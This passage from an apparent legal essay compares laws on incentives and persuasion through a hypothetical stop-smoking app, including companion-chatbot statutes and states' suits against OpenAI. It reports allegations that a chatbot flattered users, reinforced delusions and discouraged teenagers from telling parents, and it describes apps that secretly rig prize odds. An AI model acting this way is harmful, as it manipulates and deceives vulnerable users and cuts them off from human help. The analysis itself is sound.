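A company with an app much like version 3 asked the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) whether it risked penalties. The answer, HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 22-04* (2022), describes how the app works. An algorithm decides how often each user takes a test for drugs, alcohol or nicotine, and smokers film themselves breathing into a carbon monoxide monitor. Most rewards are between $1 and $3, and a user can earn at most $200 a month and $599 a year. The money goes onto a debit card that does not work in bars, casinos or cash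 machines. The rewards shrink after about four months and eventually stop.

The OIG decided not to impose penalties, although the payments could be illegal if the company intended them to generate federally funded business. It relied on a combination of facts: the programme followed a research-based protocol, the sums were small, the company did not bill federal health programmes, and many of its customers had no reason to steer patients towards treatment that those programmes paid for. The OIG therefore gave weight to the good purpose only alongside evidence that the method worked and safeguards against abuse. No other company can rely on the opinion.

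Other limits have become more generous:

- **Small gifts.** The American Society of Addiction Medicine (2020) explains that the OIG's guidance on gifts of up to $75 a year covers goods and services but not cash.
- **Support for patients.** A separate exemption protects certain tools and support that providers give patients, including some gift cards. The annual maximum was $500 in 2021 and is $623 for 2026, according to HHS OIG's *Annual Inflation Updates to the Annual Cap on Patient Engagement Tools* (2025).
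- **Federal grants.** In January 2025, the federal agency that funds addiction treatment raised its limit from $75 to $750 per patient per year, as Addiction Policy Forum's *SAMHSA Updates Guidelines for Contingency Management* (2025) reports. Network for Public Health Law's *Paying People to Refrain from Drug Use Works* notes that the rewards still cannot be cash.

An employer's health plan may charge a smoker $4,000 a year more than a non-smoking colleague, while a clinic that pays the same smoker $1,000 to quit could have to defend itself against a bribery accusation. Each limit makes sense given what it protects against, but together they make it easier to penalise smokers than to pay them to quit.

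### Payments to research participants

Research ethics boards worry that money will tempt people to ignore danger, a problem they call *undue inducement*. The Common Rule requires US researchers to minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence when seeking consent, but sets no maximum payment. Canada's policy, quoted in *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research*, warns against incentives "so large or attractive as to encourage reckless disregard of risks". EU law is stricter for drug trials on children and on adults who cannot consent, allowing researchers to cover only expenses and lost earnings.

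Scott Halpern and colleagues tested this worry in 2021 by varying what they offered people to join two real clinical trials. One compared ways to stop smoking, and the other was meant to get hospital patients walking.

| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking (654 people) | 21.8% agreed | $200: 35.9% | $500: 47.1% |
| Walking in hospital (642 people) | 45.4% agreed | $100: 48.1% | $300: 43.0% |

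Halpern's team found no sign in either trial that higher payments made people who thought the trial risky less cautious, as would be expected if money blinded people to danger. The payments also did not work mainly on people with low incomes, or reduce the time people spent reading about the risks. But both trials tested fairly safe treatments, and one of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2021) that payments might have a different effect in, for example, a cancer trial.

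Low limits on payments can also make research less fair. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed the same data and found that payments were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients.

*An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* found the changes in behaviour that critics of large payments predict. It attributes them to the effort of gathering information, and concludes that they do not justify the present limits on payments unless experiments outside the laboratory give very different results.

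*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* gives another reason for limits, which is that someone may understand the risks perfectly, not want to take part, and still find the money irresistible. On this view, better information would not solve the problem. Halpern's team asked participants whether they felt coerced and found that larger payments made no significant difference. That counts against the objection for sums of up to $500, but it is weak evidence about an offer of $10,000 to someone facing eviction.

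### Payments for voting

The strictest limit on rewards concerns elections. Section 10307 of the U.S. Code bans threats against voters in one subsection and payments to them in the next. Anyone who pays or offers to pay someone to register or vote risks a $10,000 fine and five years in prison. The ban on payments applies whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot.

The ban on paying people to register or vote has no minimum amount. Santa Cruz County's *Incentives for registering to vote or voting* warns that even cookies count as payment. The ban applies even when the purpose is public-spirited, and charities must obey it too, as Alliance for Justice's *Can Nonprofits Provide Incentives to Individuals to Register to Vote, to Vote* (2018) explains. An app that sent $5 to everyone who voted would therefore be illegal even if it favoured no party and raised turnout. Organisers may offer a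 free ride to the polling station, because that helps people vote without paying them for it.

An election result binds everyone, so one voter's consent to selling a vote cannot settle whether the payment is acceptable, even if that voter is happy with the bargain.

The law therefore does limit some rewards, but most of these limits protect interests such as medical privacy, public money or fair elections, rather than a person's freedom from control through rewards. The limits on research payments come closest to addressing the problem Skinner described. No general rule stops a company from paying adults to change their habits.

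### A social score that only gives rewards

The EU's AI Act bans some *social scoring*, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people in this way over a period of time. The ban applies if the score leads to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment" and one of these is true:

1. The treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
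2. The treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban applies even without significant harm, unlike the bans on manipulation and exploitation, and it has no exception for a good purpose. But its wording covers penalties more clearly than rewards.

Suppose a city's AI system gives residents points for volunteering, recycling and not smoking, and never deducts any. Residents with enough points move up the waiting list for public housing. If 100 flats become available each year and high scorers take 60 of them, what the city calls a reward leaves 60 other households worse off, because they have to wait longer.

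The European Commission's guidelines support applying the ban here. Under them, treatment is "unfavourable" if it is less favourable than the treatment of others, even if it causes no particular damage. Giving some people preferential treatment can therefore mean treating the rest unfavourably. Since smoking and recycling have nothing to do with the need for a home, the city's system would probably be illegal.

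It is less clear whether the city could give high scorers free museum tickets. If the museum has plenty of room, nobody else loses anything. But the tickets could still violate the ban if being treated less well than a neighbour is enough, because the condition about unrelated contexts applies however minor the treatment is. A court could avoid banning trivial perks by requiring some real disadvantage, which would fit the Commission's view that authorities should read Article 5 narrowly. A rewards-only score would then be lawful when the reward is plentiful and minor, but not when it is scarce or something people need.

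### Paying for smoke-free days

Version 3 of the app easily passes the standard test, because a user who smokes on Tuesday gets no payment for that day but is no worse off than before downloading the app. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is unlikely to apply, because the payments are made openly and the user understands them. A few euros a day will not make the offer hard to refuse unless the user is very poor.

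The result may depend on who pays. An American clinic would have to consider the laws on gifts to patients, and an American employer would have to be careful about how it checks who has smoked. In its 2016 rules, the EEOC did not count asking employees whether they use tobacco as a medical inquiry, but it did count a nicotine test as a medical examination, which has to be voluntary. The more reliably the app verifies its results, the more likely those restrictions are to apply.

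It also matters whose money is at stake. Some programmes ask smokers to pay a deposit, which they lose if they fail to quit. In a 2015 trial with 2,538 people, Halpern and colleagues compared rewards of about $800 with programmes in which $150 of that sum was the smoker's own deposit. About 90% of people accepted the reward programmes, but only 14% accepted the deposit programmes. After six months, 15.7% of those offered rewards had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits. But among people who would have accepted either, deposits worked considerably better.

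A deposit makes version 3 closer to a threat, because people normally keep their own money whether or not they smoke. The arrangement is acceptable because the smoker chose it. The company should therefore not enrol anyone by default, and it should not keep forfeited deposits, since it would then profit from every relapse.

Rewards also have to end eventually. In a 1974 follow-up article, Wexler explained the principle behind token economies: behaviour that depends on rewards tends to decline when they stop. A user who stays off cigarettes for €2 a day may start again when the payments end, unless the smoke-free months have made it easier to stay off them. A company that advertises lasting results needs evidence collected after the payments have ended.

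### Reporting relapses to the insurer

Version 4 can be a threat or the withdrawal of a discount, depending on the figures. Suppose the insurer normally charges smokers €130 a month and lowers this to €100 for anyone who uses the app. A user who relapses goes back to paying €130, the same as without the app. If the premium rises to €160 instead, relapsing leaves the user worse off than smokers who never tried to quit. The higher price is a threat, and it may be coercive if the user cannot leave the app or change insurer.

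An app that reports a user's relapse to an insurer without permission may wrong the user even if the premium stays the same. People are entitled to keep their health information private, so the report makes them worse off than they ought to be. EU data protection law normally requires explicit consent before a company can share such information with an insurer, and that consent is not valid if people would suffer for refusing. An insurer that raised the premium of everyone who declined the reports would have trouble showing that anyone had agreed freely.

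The social scoring ban leaves some room for version 4. Under the Commission's guidelines, a motor insurer may use data from a device in the car to charge dangerous drivers more, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Smoking is similarly relevant to health insurance, but not to home contents insurance or a job application, so using the user's relapse score for either of those could violate the ban.

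A threat can be wrongful even if carrying it out would be lawful. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using the threat to recruit a research subject is not. A company might have valid permission to tell a user's insurer about a relapse, but it could not threaten to do so to make the user renew a subscription. In the EU, such a threat would probably be an aggressive commercial practice.

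The company might answer that version 4 exists to save its users' lives. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's own good justifies reasoning and pleading with them, but not "visiting him with any evil in case he do otherwise". Many governments reject such a strict view and tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. But legislators set those taxes in public, and voters can remove them from office. A private company that punishes its customers for their own good has no such authority.

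### When variable rewards become manipulation

For each smoke-free day, Version 3 could pay the user €2 or give them a one-in-ten chance of winning €20. Over 30 smoke-free days, both are worth €60 on average, although about 4% of users with the daily draw would win nothing. Skinner's experiments with pigeons showed that unpredictable rewards can produce unusually persistent behaviour, and slot machines rely on the same effect.

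A reward can be unpredictable without being manipulative. Some addiction clinics let patients draw for prizes after a negative drug test. The patients know how the draw works, and it encourages them to stay off drugs, which is what they came to the clinic to do. If users of the app know the odds and prefer a draw to a fixed payment, they have made an informed choice. The company would still need to check gambling law if users paid for their chances, for example through a deposit.

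The draw becomes manipulative when it exploits users' weaknesses to make them act in ways they have not chosen. An app might reward people for opening it twenty times a day, or show near misses so that they overestimate their chances of winning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a children's game may violate the AI Act if it uses AI-designed reward schedules that encourage compulsive play. Hiding the odds in an app for adults could also be a misleading commercial practice.

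AI allows a subtler version in which the odds vary by user. Suppose the system detects that one user usually gives up after four days without a prize, so it arranges a €20 win on the fourth evening. She thinks she has been lucky and stays off cigarettes for another week. The payment is real and the result is good for her, but the company has let her believe that a win it arranged was chance. It could avoid the deception by telling users during set-up that the app improves their odds on difficult days.

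## Personalised persuasion and companion chatbots

A prize that an app arranges for one user's fourth evening without cigarettes might have no effect on anyone else. That makes the prize hard to judge under consumer law and the EU's AI Act, where the usual test is how an average person would react.

### Average people and tailored messages

A test based on the average user could miss any effect that comes from tailoring messages to different users. Suppose an app has five messages, each of which would sway a different fifth of its users, such as parents or people who worry about money. An authority that tested each message on all users would find that four in five ignored it, and might conclude that the average user can resist them all. But the app could sway everyone by matching each message to the right users. Real systems match messages much less accurately, and experiments have produced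 conflicting results about how much tailoring adds.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung described an even more changeable kind of influence in 2017. Fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is the same nudge for every customer. In what Yeung called a *hypernudge*, software keeps rearranging the choices each person sees, using three kinds of feedback:

1. A person's own behaviour changes what that person sees next.
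2. The data go back to the company, which can store them and use them for other purposes.
3. Trends across the whole population of users also change what each person sees.

If a smoker ignores one message, the app tries another, and the smoker's response affects what it sends to other smokers. An investigator who later downloads the app may see neither message. Yeung doubted that asking people to accept a privacy notice could make this kind of influence legitimate.

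EU law can partly account for personalised persuasion. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can already consider the average member of a group that a trader targets. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, they can even judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person who received it. The Commission's AI Act guidelines allow a similar approach, but neither document binds a court.

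Under some older legal doctrines, courts routinely consider the individual. When the English Court of Appeal set aside Mr Pritler's gift to his neighbour, it considered what he understood and how far he depended on her, not how an average retired teacher would have behaved. *Montgomery*, the case about risks in childbirth, requires doctors to consider both the particular patient and a reasonable one.

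An individual standard could be unfair to companies if it made them liable for reactions nobody could predict. A picture of a cigarette lighter might devastate a user because her late father owned one like it. Under a test like the one in *Montgomery*, the company would be responsible only if it knew, or should have known, how she would react. If its software chose the picture because she had written about her father, the company would struggle to argue that her distress was unforeseeable. That argument becomes weaker as companies tailor their messages more closely to each user.

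### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Tegan Cohen criticised EU law for treating vulnerability as a trait of groups. An AI system can exploit weaknesses specific to one person. For example, it can learn that a man relapses after phone calls with his brother. His age, health or income would not reveal this weakness, and the AI Act's closed list of vulnerabilities would not help him.

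One reply is that the Act's general ban on manipulation protects everybody, and could apply to an app that exploits those phone calls.

The general ban protects lonely adults too, but it is harder to enforce. If an app exploits a 40-year-old's loneliness, an authority has to prove both a prohibited technique and an impaired decision. It doesn't have to prove either if the app exploits a 14-year-old's immaturity.

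The specific limits on profiling in the proposed Digital Fairness Act apply to advertising and prices, so they would not stop a health app from tailoring its own advice.

Legislators have a practical reason to define vulnerability by group. A company can check a user's age once, but it would have to monitor people closely to find out who is lonely on a given evening. A duty to look for individual weaknesses would give companies the information they need to exploit those weaknesses. A safer rule would hold a company responsible for the weaknesses its system has already found or used, without requiring it to search for more.

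### When tailoring helps

An AI system could personalise a leaflet about nicotine patches by shortening its sentences for a weak reader, translating it into Turkish, or describing its diagrams to a blind user. It could also put the warning about heart disease first for a user with a heart condition. Each change makes the user better able to decide, which is the opposite of material distortion.

A ban on all tailoring would hurt many of the people whom rules on vulnerability are supposed to protect. People with dyslexia or an intellectual disability, for example, would receive the same text as everyone else, written for the average reader.

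Banning the use of sensitive data would not separate good tailoring from bad either. Suppose an app knows that a user sleeps badly. It could warn him that nicotine patches sometimes disturb sleep, which gives him a reason that applies to him. It could also exploit the same information by waiting until two in the morning, when he is exhausted and least able to think, to offer him an expensive subscription.

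An app might remind a father of his daughter at a quarter to ten, just before he usually relapses. The reminder gives him a real reason to resist when he needs it, but that is also when he finds it hardest to think clearly. The company would be in a much better legal position if he had chosen the subject and the hour himself.

### New York's list of banned features

Several American states have stopped asking how an average or individual user would react and have regulated the chatbot's features instead. The strictest of these laws is New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors:

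| Banned feature | Example in a health chatbot |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions | "I was so worried about you" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "I'm your friend" or "I'm your nurse" |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | "Please do it for me" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the bravest person I know" |
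| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| Using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | Mentioning a tablet the user missed last week |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Denying that it is software |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
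| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Recommending a starvation diet |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | "Don't tell your mother about our chats" |
| Putting engagement ahead of its safety rules | Prolonging a dangerous conversation |
| Sexually explicit material | Sexual role play |

The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

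It also affects adults. A company may offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so adults whose age it has not checked must get the restricted version. Until the attorney general makes more detailed rules, a company can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of proving age, including at least one that needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

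Exemptions cover customer service chatbots, tools for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, and systems that businesses use internally. The first two apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The attorney general can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

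None of the exemptions covers health or benefit to the user. Suppose a 15-year-old with epilepsy and few friends often skips her tablets, which puts her at risk of a seizure. Her chatbot tells her each evening that it cares about her and will be sad if she misses a dose, and she starts taking her tablets more regularly. The company has still broken the law, because the message simulates emotion, implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal. The state does not have to prove harm, and evidence of fewer seizures would be no defence. The law also makes no exception for parental permission and voids any contract term that waives liability.

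Even an unemotional chatbot could violate the law by using information from earlier conversations. If the girl typed in the times she takes her tablets on Monday, the chatbot could not legally use them on Tuesday. The restriction covers only information "acquired from the user", so the company could probably avoid it by getting the times from her clinic. The restriction would also apply if a chatbot learned from a pupil last week that he has dyslexia and used that to give him simpler text today.

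### California, other states and China

California's SB 243 imposes much lighter requirements. It was signed on 13 October 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is AI, have a protocol for users in crisis, give extra notices to users they know are minors, and report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. One of those notices reminds minors at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

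SB 243 does not forbid chatbots from expressing affection. The epilepsy company could keep its evening message if it provided the notices and the crisis protocol, and would not need to show that the message helped users. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and attempts to increase engagement, but legislators removed those restrictions before passing the bill.

On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

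*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026, before New York added S9051B to its earlier companion law. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Ten add protections for minors, generally including reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement, such as points or rewards. Several also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

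The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are the broadest and include general conversational services, according to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. In every state Eichen discusses, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public is responsible, whoever made the underlying model, so a clinic that put another company's chatbot on its website would have to comply. Enforcement also differs. Some of the laws, such as Oregon's and Washington's, let individuals sue for fixed sums, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

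Colorado and Connecticut come closest to regulating affection. Colorado requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from producing a response for a minor that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". A character that congratulates the girl on taking her tablet might be acceptable, but one that pleads that it needs her would be much harder to defend. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This resembles the bill Newsom vetoed. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

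China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would ban emotional manipulation and services designed to replace social contact or make users dependent. It would also require an easy way to leave a conversation, which would rule out many of the emotional replies that researchers have found companion apps give when users say goodbye. But minors could use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent.

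| Law or draft | Could the chatbot show the girl affection? | Would the benefit to her health be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, with notices and a crisis protocol | The company would not need one |
| Colorado | Perhaps, if it avoids simulating emotional dependence | Not directly, because the duty concerns the company's safeguards |
| Connecticut | Only if the listed harms are not reasonably foreseeable | No general defence; narrow exceptions for mental health services |
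| China's 2025 draft | Yes, with a guardian's consent and without manipulation | No |

### Arguments about flat bans

Supporters of New York's approach want to protect children before the evidence is complete. Common Sense Media, a campaign group, helped develop the bill. Its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), argues that the bill makes AI safer for children by removing features that simulate companionship. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, pointed to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose family blames his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Bores said legislators could no longer tell parents that they were "not taking the safety of their children seriously". The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

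Proof of harm tends to come late. A teenager may confide in a chatbot for years, far longer than the experiment on emotional farewells lasted, and researchers could not ethically try to make teenagers dependent on a chatbot to see what happens. If lawmakers wait for conclusive evidence, the law might protect only the next generation of children.

With a list, companies also know what to avoid, and courts don't have to measure one child's dependence. But some items on New York's list are much clearer than others. A company can easily test whether its chatbot uses information from last week, but it is harder to judge whether "Well done, that's five days" is encouragement or flattery. The ban on personal opinions could apply when a pupil asks which of two essay openings is better and the chatbot replies that it prefers the second.

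Opponents argue that the bans deprive children of useful help. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover tutoring software, language-learning apps and accessibility tools, none of which, in its view, cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The Business Council represents companies that would have to comply, and the final law does exempt some single-purpose tools. The law also bans features rather than whole chatbots, so a tutoring chatbot can still explain algebra, but it could not use what a pupil told it last month about panicking in exams.

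The loss could be greater for a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. The Therabot trial gives some reason to think that chatbots can help people in distress, but its participants were adults, and it does not show that a chatbot must pretend to have feelings to help a teenager.

The rules also burden adults, who have to prove their age to use a companion that is warm or remembers what they tell it. Some will not want a company to link their identity to their most private conversations. New York reduces this risk by requiring companies to offer an alternative to identity documents and to delete the information after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

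The argument for a flat ban is very strong for features such as encouraging secrecy or self-harm, which are dangerous and have no plausible benefit. It is weakest for memory, which can make a health chatbot both safer and more useful. Affection falls in between, and legislators could allow it in products that clinicians supervise and researchers have tested on teenagers. The girl with epilepsy would then still have a lawful option, but a company could not qualify for the exception just by claiming to mean well.

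### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The states coordinated their actions, and the complaints share lawyers and large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits cover many subjects, including AI agents that hacked other companies, but part of the case concerns manipulation.

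*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. In an announcement that appears in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska accuses the company of designing ChatGPT to "feign human compassion". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

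These claims resemble undue influence, but the states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. Iowa, for example, is suing under its Consumer Fraud Act (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). The central accusation is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it knew of serious risks. New Mexico used a similar argument against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief.

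The states could therefore win without a court deciding that feigned compassion is itself unlawful. If OpenAI made false statements about safety, it could not excuse them by showing that ChatGPT comforts millions of other people. Benefits might count for more in Arizona, where the state is challenging the chatbot's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Arizona's courts may use federal interpretations as a guide, and the federal unfairness test weighs benefits against injury.

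Arkansas also distinguishes between groups of victims: it seeks $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The extra penalty would not cover harm to a lonely 40-year-old without a disability, even if ChatGPT had learned to exploit that person's loneliness effectively.

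OpenAI says it has built strong age-specific protections, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. It will probably also argue that the people harmed were already in crisis and that ChatGPT's output is protected speech. The courts have yet to decide whether the states' allegations are true.

### The disappointed character

If a 16-year-old in New York used version 5 of the stop-smoking app, the app's disappointed character would violate S9051B in several ways. The character appears to have emotions, implies a relationship, makes emotional appeals and remembers earlier relapses. Calling it fictional would not avoid the violation, because the law expressly covers fictional characters.

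The company could still give the teenager facts about smoking and answer questions. It could probably also keep a counter of smoke-free days if ordinary software ran it separately from the chatbot. It could keep the disappointed character if a person wrote every message in advance, because S9051B applies only to generative AI. A fixed cartoon's messages would be less tailored to one teenager's vulnerabilities, which is a reason to treat it differently, but they might still make a user who is fond of the character feel guilty.

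In California, the company could show the same teenager the AI-generated character if it provided the required notices and crisis protocol. In the EU, an authority could consider the character's effect on a particular user if the company had tailored it closely to that user. Most users might ignore the character's disappointment, but one who had recently lost a parent might stop sleeping. If the app had recorded the bereavement and made the character sadder because of it, the company would have a poor defence if it relied on the average user's reaction.

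New York's S9051B gives adults much less protection. Once a smoker has proved he is over 18, it lets the character flatter him, plead with him and remember everything he has told it. The state's earlier companion law would still require notices, at the start and every three hours, that he is talking to AI. He would have to rely on general consumer law if the company had lied about the app, and on the doctrine of undue influence if the character had persuaded him to give away his savings.

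## Freedom of thought and freedom of speech

Human rights law protects both the persuader's freedom of speech and the listener's freedom of thought. New York's ban on chatbots that flatter teenagers or plead with them limits what companies' software may write, and companies can call that censorship. Supporters can answer that teenagers have a right to form their own thoughts.

### An absolute right with uncertain limits

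The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (Article 18) and the European Convention on Human Rights (Article 9) guarantee freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Both distinguish holding a belief from acting on it. A government may restrict how people *manifest* a belief, for instance by preaching, if the restriction has a legal basis and is necessary to protect health, public order or other people's rights. It may not interfere with the inner freedom to hold the belief, and the Covenant allows no exception even in a public emergency.

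A good purpose therefore cannot justify a violation. If the hidden images in version 2 of the stop-smoking app violated smokers' freedom of thought, a government that used them could not defend itself by pointing to the lives they saved. The outcome depends on what counts as a violation, and courts have said little about that. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, observed that even the European Court of Human Rights tends to avoid the question.

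Shaheed describes three kinds of influence that scholars think could violate the right. They are coercion, direct alteration of the brain without consent, and manipulation. Ordinary persuasion is not among them. For manipulation, Shaheed suggests judging each case by factors that include these four:

| Factor | Version 2: hidden images | Version 5: disappointed character |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent:** did the person freely agree, knowing enough? | No | To the character, but perhaps not to the methods that build attachment |
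| **Concealment:** would a reasonable person notice the influence? | No | Partly |
| **Power:** does the influencer exploit an imbalance? | Yes, since only the company knows about the images | More so as the user comes to depend on the character |
| **Harm:** does the influence aim at harm or cause it? | Probably not | Possibly, if the user becomes dependent |

Commentators disagree about the last factor, harm. Some think it separates manipulation from acceptable influence, while others think it only makes manipulation worse. Shaheed adds that influence can interfere with freedom of thought by undermining rational decision-making, even when it aims at something most people consider good. That would cover version 2, but his report is advisory, and he does not claim to settle the matter.

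In the Council of Europe's *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), which is also non-binding, ministers from its member states called for public debate on where permissible persuasion ends. They suggested that unacceptable manipulation may be subliminal, exploit vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroach on the independence and authenticity of people's decisions. None of these criteria requires harm, so the hidden images would qualify even if every user quit. But automatic enrolment in a pension plan also relies on a bias, and few people would call it a human rights violation.

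Because freedom of thought is an absolute right, judges cannot weigh benefits against a violation once they have found one. They are likely to weigh those benefits earlier, when deciding what counts as a violation. A court that might otherwise have to condemn every cafeteria layout designed to steer people's choices has a strong reason to reserve the right for extreme cases. Freedom of thought could then protect people fully against brainwashing but very little against a chatbot that makes them feel guilty.

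The treaties also bind states rather than companies. A smoker could not sue the app's maker in the European Court of Human Rights, but could argue that the state had failed to protect its citizens from the app.

### Sincere persuaders in two Greek cases

The court's closest cases involve believers who thought they were bringing people the truth. Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs by offering inducements, by fraud, or by taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

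*Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) concerned a Jehovah's Witness who, with his wife, visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor and talked to her about their faith. The cantor called the police, and the Greek courts convicted Mr Kokkinakis of exploiting the woman's inexperience. The European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that the conviction violated his freedom of religion. That freedom includes the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because otherwise the freedom to change religion would mean little in practice.

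The Court distinguished bearing witness from "improper proselytism". It took its examples of the latter from a 1956 church report: offering material or social advantages to win new members, putting improper pressure on people in distress, and using violence or brainwashing. It declined to define the term in general. The Greek courts had overlooked the distinction, repeating the words of the statute without identifying anything improper that Mr Kokkinakis had done. An authority that accuses a chatbot of exploiting its users would likewise need to identify an improper method.

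The judges disagreed about whether the state should protect people from persuasion at all. Judge Pettiti thought it dangerous to let the state assess a person's weakness in order to punish whoever had talked to them. Judge Martens argued that the state must in principle treat everyone as capable of deciding their own fate. Judge Valticos, dissenting, saw a naive woman facing an experienced salesman of religion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-persuade champion debaters, which strengthens Valticos's argument.

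*Case of Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) concerned three air force officers who had tried to convert lower-ranking airmen and civilians. The officers belonged to the Pentecostal Church, whose members have a duty to talk to others about their faith, according to the Council of Europe's case summary, *Larissis and Others v. Greece*. The Court found no evidence that the officers had used threats or inducements on the airmen. It still accepted the convictions for approaching them, because military rank makes it hard for a subordinate to rebuff a superior or leave the conversation. Two of the airmen had felt pressure, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". The Court reached the same conclusion about a third, although he had testified that he started the discussions himself and felt no pressure.

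The convictions for approaching civilians did violate the officers' rights. One civilian, Mrs Zounara, was distressed by the breakdown of her marriage, but she had sought the officers out and was later able to break with their church. The Court did not think her distress alone meant she needed special protection.

The officers were presumably as sincere with the airmen as with Mrs Zounara, so the relationship made the difference. A stop-smoking chatbot would raise the same concern if a prison or an army gave it to people under its authority. The maker of version 5 has no rank over its users, so they are more like Mrs Zounara. That comparison weakens if a user has become too attached to the character to leave. The Court's remark about unconscious pressure also matters for AI, because software can pressure users in ways that nobody at the company planned.

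Both judgments treat offering material advantages as an improper way to win converts. Version 3 pays users for not smoking but leaves them free to believe what they like about cigarettes, so it is not improper on this ground. Paying them to join a campaign against tobacco would be closer to the Court's example.

However, neither case shows that a state *must* ban manipulation. The persuaders brought the complaints, so the Court decided only when a state *may* punish them, not whether they had violated anyone else's freedom of thought.

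### Why American law protects persuasion

The First Amendment protects speech from the government. A law that restricts speech because of its content is usually valid only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called *strict scrutiny*. The exceptions cover a few categories of speech, such as fraud, true threats and incitement to imminent lawless action, but not speech that is unusually persuasive.

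In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Personalised persuasion therefore has some constitutional protection, although doctors are better placed than most people to evaluate a sales pitch.

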